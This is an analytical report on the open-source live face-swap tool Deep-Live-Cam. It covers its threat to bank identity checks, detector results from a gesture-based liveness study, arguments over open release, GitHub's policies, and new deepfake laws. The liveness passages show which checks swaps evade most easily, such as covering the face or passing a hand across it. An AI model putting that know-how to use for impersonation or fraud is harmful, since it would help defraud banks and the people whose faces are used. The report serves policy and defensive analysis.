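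These counts come from the tools' websites and documentation, because the reviewers did not run the face-swap tools. Developers may exaggerate what a tool can do or omit its weaknesses. Deep-Live-Cam was famous during the period and would fit the description of a live tool, but nobody outside the project can tell whether it was among the five because the names were removed.

The review's summary warns that some tools can already undermine KYC checks, but its forecast describes the tools it evaluated as having "limited ability to bypass advanced KYC systems". Both statements can be true if many banks still use weak checks.

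The World Economic Forum cites a 783% rise in injection attacks during 2024, a figure from iProov, a company that sells identity checks. In an injection attack, someone feeds a false picture into the check in place of the camera's. That picture can be a live swap or a recording, so the figure is not a count of face swaps. It also doesn't show how common the attacks are, because it comes without a starting number. In April 2026 Biometric Update attributed the 783% figure to another company, CaraComp, without giving the period it covered.

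### How well a check can catch a live swap

*Not All Challenges Are Equal* has the most relevant measurements because its FaceFusion attacks used inswapper, the same model Deep-Live-Cam uses. However, the two tools process the image differently before and after the model runs. Of the 108 sessions, 36 used FaceFusion, 36 used DeepFaceLive, and 36 showed people's real faces.

In each session, the person sat still for two seconds, then made five to nine gestures in random order, such as turning the head, smiling or covering an eye. Meanwhile, a detector that had not been trained on either program scored the picture for signs of manipulation.

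The results use AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine session. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The AUC was 0.878 while people sat still and rose to 0.988 with scores averaged over all the gestures in a session. The table shows each kind of gesture separately.

| What the person did | AUC against DeepFaceLive | AUC against FaceFusion |
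|---|---|---|
| Sat still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changed expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turned or leaned the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covered part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Combined gestures | 0.932 | 0.867 |

The test included only six people, so most of these differences are too uncertain to rank the gestures. Surprisingly, the clearest difference was that covering the face made FaceFusion harder to detect than sitting still. This may be because FaceFusion was using a mask that keeps hands and other objects in front of the swapped face, but the researchers did not repeat the test without it.

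In 2025, Unit 42 recommended passing a hand across the face as apparently the most effective way to expose a swap. The Haotian AI test and the FaceFusion result both suggest that a swap can now pass this check, so an interviewer who relies on it alone could be fooled.

Response time also helped separate attacks from genuine sessions, with an AUC of 0.732 when used alone. People showing their own faces took a median of 3.1 seconds to complete a gesture that the system accepted, compared with 3.6 seconds for people using FaceFusion and 4.0 for those using DeepFaceLive. Part of the delay comes from the computer generating the swap, so a faster machine might shorten it.

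The complete system, which combined the detector with the gestures, judged 94.4% of sessions correctly. It missed two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). That rate of false rejections would be a serious problem for a bank. If one applicant in 1,000 used a face swap, then out of 100,000 applicants the system would catch about 97 of the 100 impostors but also reject about 11,100 honest customers. The bank would have to check everyone it flagged a second time, perhaps using staff, and more than 99% of those people would be genuine.

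Error rates in practice could be higher or lower than this. All six participants came from one broad ethnic group and sat in diffuse daylight in front of a good webcam, whereas a bank's customers use whatever phone and lighting they have.

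## Should such tools be openly released? The argument from 2024 to 2026

Deep-Live-Cam's repository is still on GitHub, and there seem to be no reports that GitHub or the developers took it down, even temporarily, after the alarm of August 2024. Ecosyste.ms marks two entries for the project as "removed", but they belong to an index of packages for the Go programming language, which is separate from the GitHub repository.

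The project also kept growing, from 39,728 stars and 5,810 forks in November 2024 to about 98,000 stars and 14,000 forks in November 2026. Star History's *hacksider/Deep-Live-Cam* gives 90,500 stars for April 2026, so growth slowed from about 3,000 new stars a month before then to about 1,100 a month afterwards. In the year to November 2026, 32 people made 138 changes to the project. A star takes one click and may mean only curiosity, so star counts don't measure how many people run the program.

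### What changes when the code is public

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) analysed large general-purpose AI models that anyone can download. Deep-Live-Cam is far smaller, but much of the analysis also applies to it. Its users can remove any safeguard, and its developers cannot recall copies or see how people use them.

The operator of a face-swapping website has more control than Deep-Live-Cam's developers. Every photograph passes through its servers, so it can refuse some pictures, keep records and close accounts if it chooses to. According to Euronews (2026), by early January 2026 Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's X, was making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, dozens of which involved children. X restricted the feature only after a public backlash, and users still found ways around the restrictions. Hosting let X change the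 service for everyone at once, which Deep-Live-Cam's developers cannot do, but it did not prevent the abuse.

### How deepfake developers see their responsibility

Deep-Live-Cam's developers have written little about why they think releasing it is justified. The best evidence on how such developers think comes from a different project. In *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed eleven people who developed, supported, moderated or used an unnamed open-source deepfake program. The researchers chose the project because it had taken a public stand on ethics, and its moderators banned people for even discussing explicit material. Developers of other deepfake tools may well care less about ethics.

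Many of those interviewed felt they had no power over what users did. They appealed to "Freedom 0", the free-software principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose. Widder explains the reasoning behind it in Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022). The Free Software Foundation opposes even a licence term against torture, because it thinks such a term would be unenforceable and a patchwork of them would drive people to proprietary software. That is a serious argument about licences, but it doesn't show that developers are helpless. Widder and colleagues note that one leader who lamented having no control over users had helped to choose the licence.

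Another common defence was that the program is only a tool. One contributor said that nobody blames the paint manufacturer for an offensive painting. Widder and colleagues answer that a tool's design makes some uses easier than others, and one participant partly agreed. He said that people who wanted to make abusive pornography mostly wanted the result and had little interest in how the software worked, so built-in restrictions would stop many of them, though not the good programmers.

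The project's leaders had considered a content filter and a watermark but rejected both. They argued that anyone could remove these safeguards, and that users who disliked them would move to a fork with no ethical rules or moderation. That risk is real, but its size depends on how many people would switch, which nobody in the study had measured.

The leaders refused to give technical help to people making pornography. But one leader sometimes learned from crash reports that users were making pornographic deepfakes, and he tried not to look at that part because the reports helped him improve the software.

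Finally, many participants thought that deepfakes would spread whatever they did. "This genie's out of the bottle", one said. Coraline Ada Ehmke, a critic of unrestricted open-source licences, asks whether such justifications are "comforting fictions". The inevitability argument can be at least partly tested, because it depends on what other tools could already do.

### Benefits, and who bears the costs

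A free program lets a satirist with no budget appear as a politician, a use that a cautious company might forbid on its own service. Open code also protects users from malicious developers. One of Widder's participants recalled a closed deepfake app whose developer had hidden a cryptocurrency miner in it to make money using other people's computers.

Running the program locally protects the privacy of the person at the webcam, because their video doesn't have to go to a company. The person in the source photograph gains nothing from this, and is less likely to find out about the swap than if a company kept records.

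Research is the benefit of open release with the best evidence. GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) compares deepfake code to malware, which security researchers study in order to detect it. Researchers have used face-swap tools in the same way, as TrendAI did with Deep-Live-Cam. Developers could instead restrict such tools to approved researchers, but small teams might not get access, and restricted models leak. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's language model LLaMA 1, which leaked in 2023 even though Meta had tried to limit it to approved users.

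Some of Widder's participants argued that more deepfakes would "inoculate" the public by teaching people not to trust video blindly. The viral clips of August 2024 probably taught some people that. But people can learn it from the clips without having the software, and a public that distrusts all video will also doubt genuine recordings.

One objection to open release is that the user benefits while the harm falls on the person whose face is used and on whoever is deceived, neither of whom consented. Defenders of release reply that the law should punish the impostor, as it does in cases of telephone fraud. That works when the police can find the impostor, but it helps less when a pensioner has sent savings to a gang in another country.

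### What did Deep-Live-Cam add?

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing it. The example below applies them to a fraudster planning a video call in July 2024, the month before Deep-Live-Cam went viral.

1. *Identify the threat.* The fraudster has one photograph of a company director, or of an attractive stranger, and a computer with a good graphics card. The aim is to persuade the person on the call to send money.
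2. *Establish the existing risk.* DeepFaceLive already offered free live swaps from one photograph. The Yahoo Boys were already using live swaps in romance scams. People were also promoting face-swap tools on criminal forums and Telegram around this time, although it is hard to establish what the paid ones cost that month or how well they worked.
3. *Establish the existing defences.* An accountant can call the director back on a known number, and a company can require a second person to approve large payments. These precautions work equally well against every face-swap program because nobody has to recognise the fake.
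4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* Deep-Live-Cam was no cheaper than DeepFaceLive, since both were free, though it undercut any paid service. It could do little that was new. It was probably easier to use, and far more people heard of it. A guide to it appeared on a criminal forum within three months.
5. *Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk.* Banks can add gesture tests, at the price of rejecting some honest customers. For companies, the precautions in step 3 are cheaper and still work.
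6. *State the uncertainties.* Nobody has published a count of frauds by program before and after August 2024. Step 4 therefore compares tools, not the harm people did with them.

An organised gang probably gained little from the release. A beginner who had never heard of DeepFaceLive gained more, mostly through the publicity and the simpler set-up. Later ready-made builds made the tool even easier to start using. The argument that such tools were inevitable is therefore mostly right about the technology, but much weaker when applied to the number of people able to use it.

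How much a new tool seems to add depends on what it is compared with. At each step from DeepFaceLab to roop to Deep-Live-Cam, a developer could truthfully say that the new program added little to the one before. But the combined change since 2018 is very large, and no single developer is responsible for it.

The conclusion is different for sexual deepfakes. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image-generation models posed considerable marginal risk here, because users can adapt them to depict a particular person. They counted face swapping among the older methods. Deep-Live-Cam's live mode adds little to this kind of abuse, since roop could already swap faces in stored video.

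Kapoor and colleagues also applied their six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six of them incomplete. They acknowledge that incomplete evidence of harm doesn't establish safety. The co-authors include employees of GitHub and Hugging Face, which host open models and so have a stake in the outcome. The method leaves out the benefits of release, so even a reliable estimate of marginal risk wouldn't settle whether a developer should publish.

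### What GitHub forbids

GitHub could remove the main repository at any time. It proposed a rule on deepfake tools in April 2024 and put it into effect after a 30-day comment period, so the rule was probably in place when Deep-Live-Cam went viral. The first version prohibited projects that were designed for or encouraged non-consensual intimate images or disinformation.

The current version, GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools*, forbids three purposes: sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda and sexually explicit media of people without their consent. A separate policy, *Misinformation and disinformation*, now covers manipulated media likely to mislead people in a way that may harm the public interest. The synthetic media policy does not list fraud or impersonation, although they dominated the coverage of Deep-Live-Cam.

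GitHub judges a project in context, including its settings, its marketing and the sites it links to. By that standard, the word "uncensored" and a filter that was off by default counted against Deep-Live-Cam, while the disclaimer and the harmless examples in the README counted in its favor. GitHub does not appear to have explained publicly why it left the project up.

GitHub did act against DeepFaceLab. In the public discussion of *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, the tool's developer, iperov, wrote that GitHub was going to remove the repository in three days. A GitHub employee replied that the company wanted the project to stay, with a few changes, and that projects could no longer link to sites promoting non-consensual intimate images. iperov objected that the links led only to a forum, and said a new face-replacement method would now go only to "VIP customers". GitHub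 was asking for changes to a web page, which would not affect what the software could do. iperov's threat also shows a drawback of enforcement, since researchers can't study a tool that its developer sells privately.

GitHub had earlier put the project in Widder's study behind a login page. To get the restriction lifted, a leader adopted a code of conduct, and he also worked with GitHub to remove pornographic images from old discussions. Pressure from a host can evidently change how a project behaves when its leaders want people to be able to find it. But the leaders complained that a rival whose page linked directly to a pornographic site had apparently faced no such limit.

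Other commenters found the 2024 rule too vague and wanted GitHub to target harmful images instead of tools. GitHub answered that the rule would not affect general-purpose tools. That reassures most developers, but it also lets a face-swap program avoid the rule by remaining general-purpose.

### What the law requires

Deep-Live-Cam's developers said they might add watermarks or close the project if the law required it, but most of the new laws deal with other matters.

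| Rule | Whom it reaches | Would it trigger the watermark promise? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, marking duty | Toolmaker | Possibly, if the developers legally count as a provider |
| EU AI Act, ban on systems for sexual deepfakes | Toolmaker and user | No, but it may require a working content filter |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who publish intimate images, and platforms that host them | No |
| US NO FAKES bill, 2025 version | Users, platforms and makers of tools aimed at particular people | No |
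| UK measures on intimate deepfakes | Users, and makers and suppliers of "nudification" tools under a planned ban | No |

The best candidate is the marking duty in Article 50(2) of the AI Act, which requires a provider to mark synthetic images and video in a form that software can read. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that new systems had to comply from 2 August 2026 and older ones by 2 December 2026. The Act exempts much open-source software from its rules, but not from this one.

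It is unclear whether the developers count as providers under the Act, which covers systems that someone supplies as part of a commercial activity, even for free. A hobby repository might fall outside that definition, but ready-made builds advertised with "special priority support" look more like a business. In mid-November, two weeks before the deadline, none of the packages listed by Ecosyste.ms was a dedicated watermarking tool, though the developers could add a simple mark with the image software they already use.

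Even full compliance would do little to help someone on a video call. The mark only has to be machine-readable, so the person watching might not see it, and the call software's compression could damage it.

The EU's new ban on systems that produce realistic sexual material of an identifiable person without explicit consent applies from December 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. The text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers a toolmaker whose system is intended to produce such material. It also covers a toolmaker if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, users can get it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

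A face-swap program could well meet the second test. Swapping a face into a pornographic video is a foreseeable use, and a filter that is off by default, as in the copy on Hugging Face, would be a poor defence. However, the law does not treat a system's changes as manipulation if they neither expose more of the body nor alter the nature of the sexual activity shown. Read literally, that exception could cover a face swap, which changes only whose body it appears to be. A court would probably reject that reading, because the introduction to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives innocent examples, such as changing the background or the contrast.

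AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that open-source providers who take reasonable precautions should not be liable when others misuse their systems. The final law partly reflects this, because its introduction says that corrective measures must be reasonable given how the provider distributes the system, including as open source. On the other side, Belén Luna Sanz, a women's and digital rights advocate, told Tech Policy Press (*EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*) that requiring an identifiable victim makes protection harder to obtain. This requirement should matter less for face swaps, since a recognisable face is enough to identify someone.

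In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, of people without their consent. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, objected that the short deadline would push platforms to delete lawful material. The law does not require anyone to remove face-swap software.

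The NO FAKES bill would give people a federal right over digital replicas of their face and voice. The version introduced in April 2025 would also apply to makers of tools designed primarily to imitate specifically identified people without permission. Deep-Live-Cam accepts any face, so it would probably fall outside that definition. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it by the start of January 2027.

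Britain made it an offence from early 2026 to create intimate deepfakes of an adult without consent. In December 2025 the government also announced a ban on creating and supplying nudification tools. That ban is aimed at toolmakers, but Deep-Live-Cam is not a nudification tool.

The sharpest dispute over open source has been in California. As passed in 2024, the state's AI Transparency Act requires providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users to mark AI-generated media. SB 1000, a bill to amend the act, would require providers to revoke the licence of anyone they know has modified a system so that it no longer complies. In June 2026 GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs objected that open-source licences are irrevocable. They preferred the EU's code of practice. According to GitHub, that code only requires open-source developers to document good practice for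 later users.

Kühn (2026) disagreed in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, written for the Software Freedom Conservancy. Kühn argued that licences in the GPL family already end for people who break their terms, and forbid anyone who cannot obey both the licence and the law from distributing the program. Kühn added that the big companies' systems aren't free software, so the conflict is imaginary. Deep-Live-Cam's code does carry a GPL-family licence, which makes it a better test of the argument than those companies' systems.

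It is not known whether Deep-Live-Cam has a million monthly users. Even if it did, the amendment would reach only people the developers could identify. They could find someone who published a fork without the watermark, but not a fraudster who removed it from a private copy.
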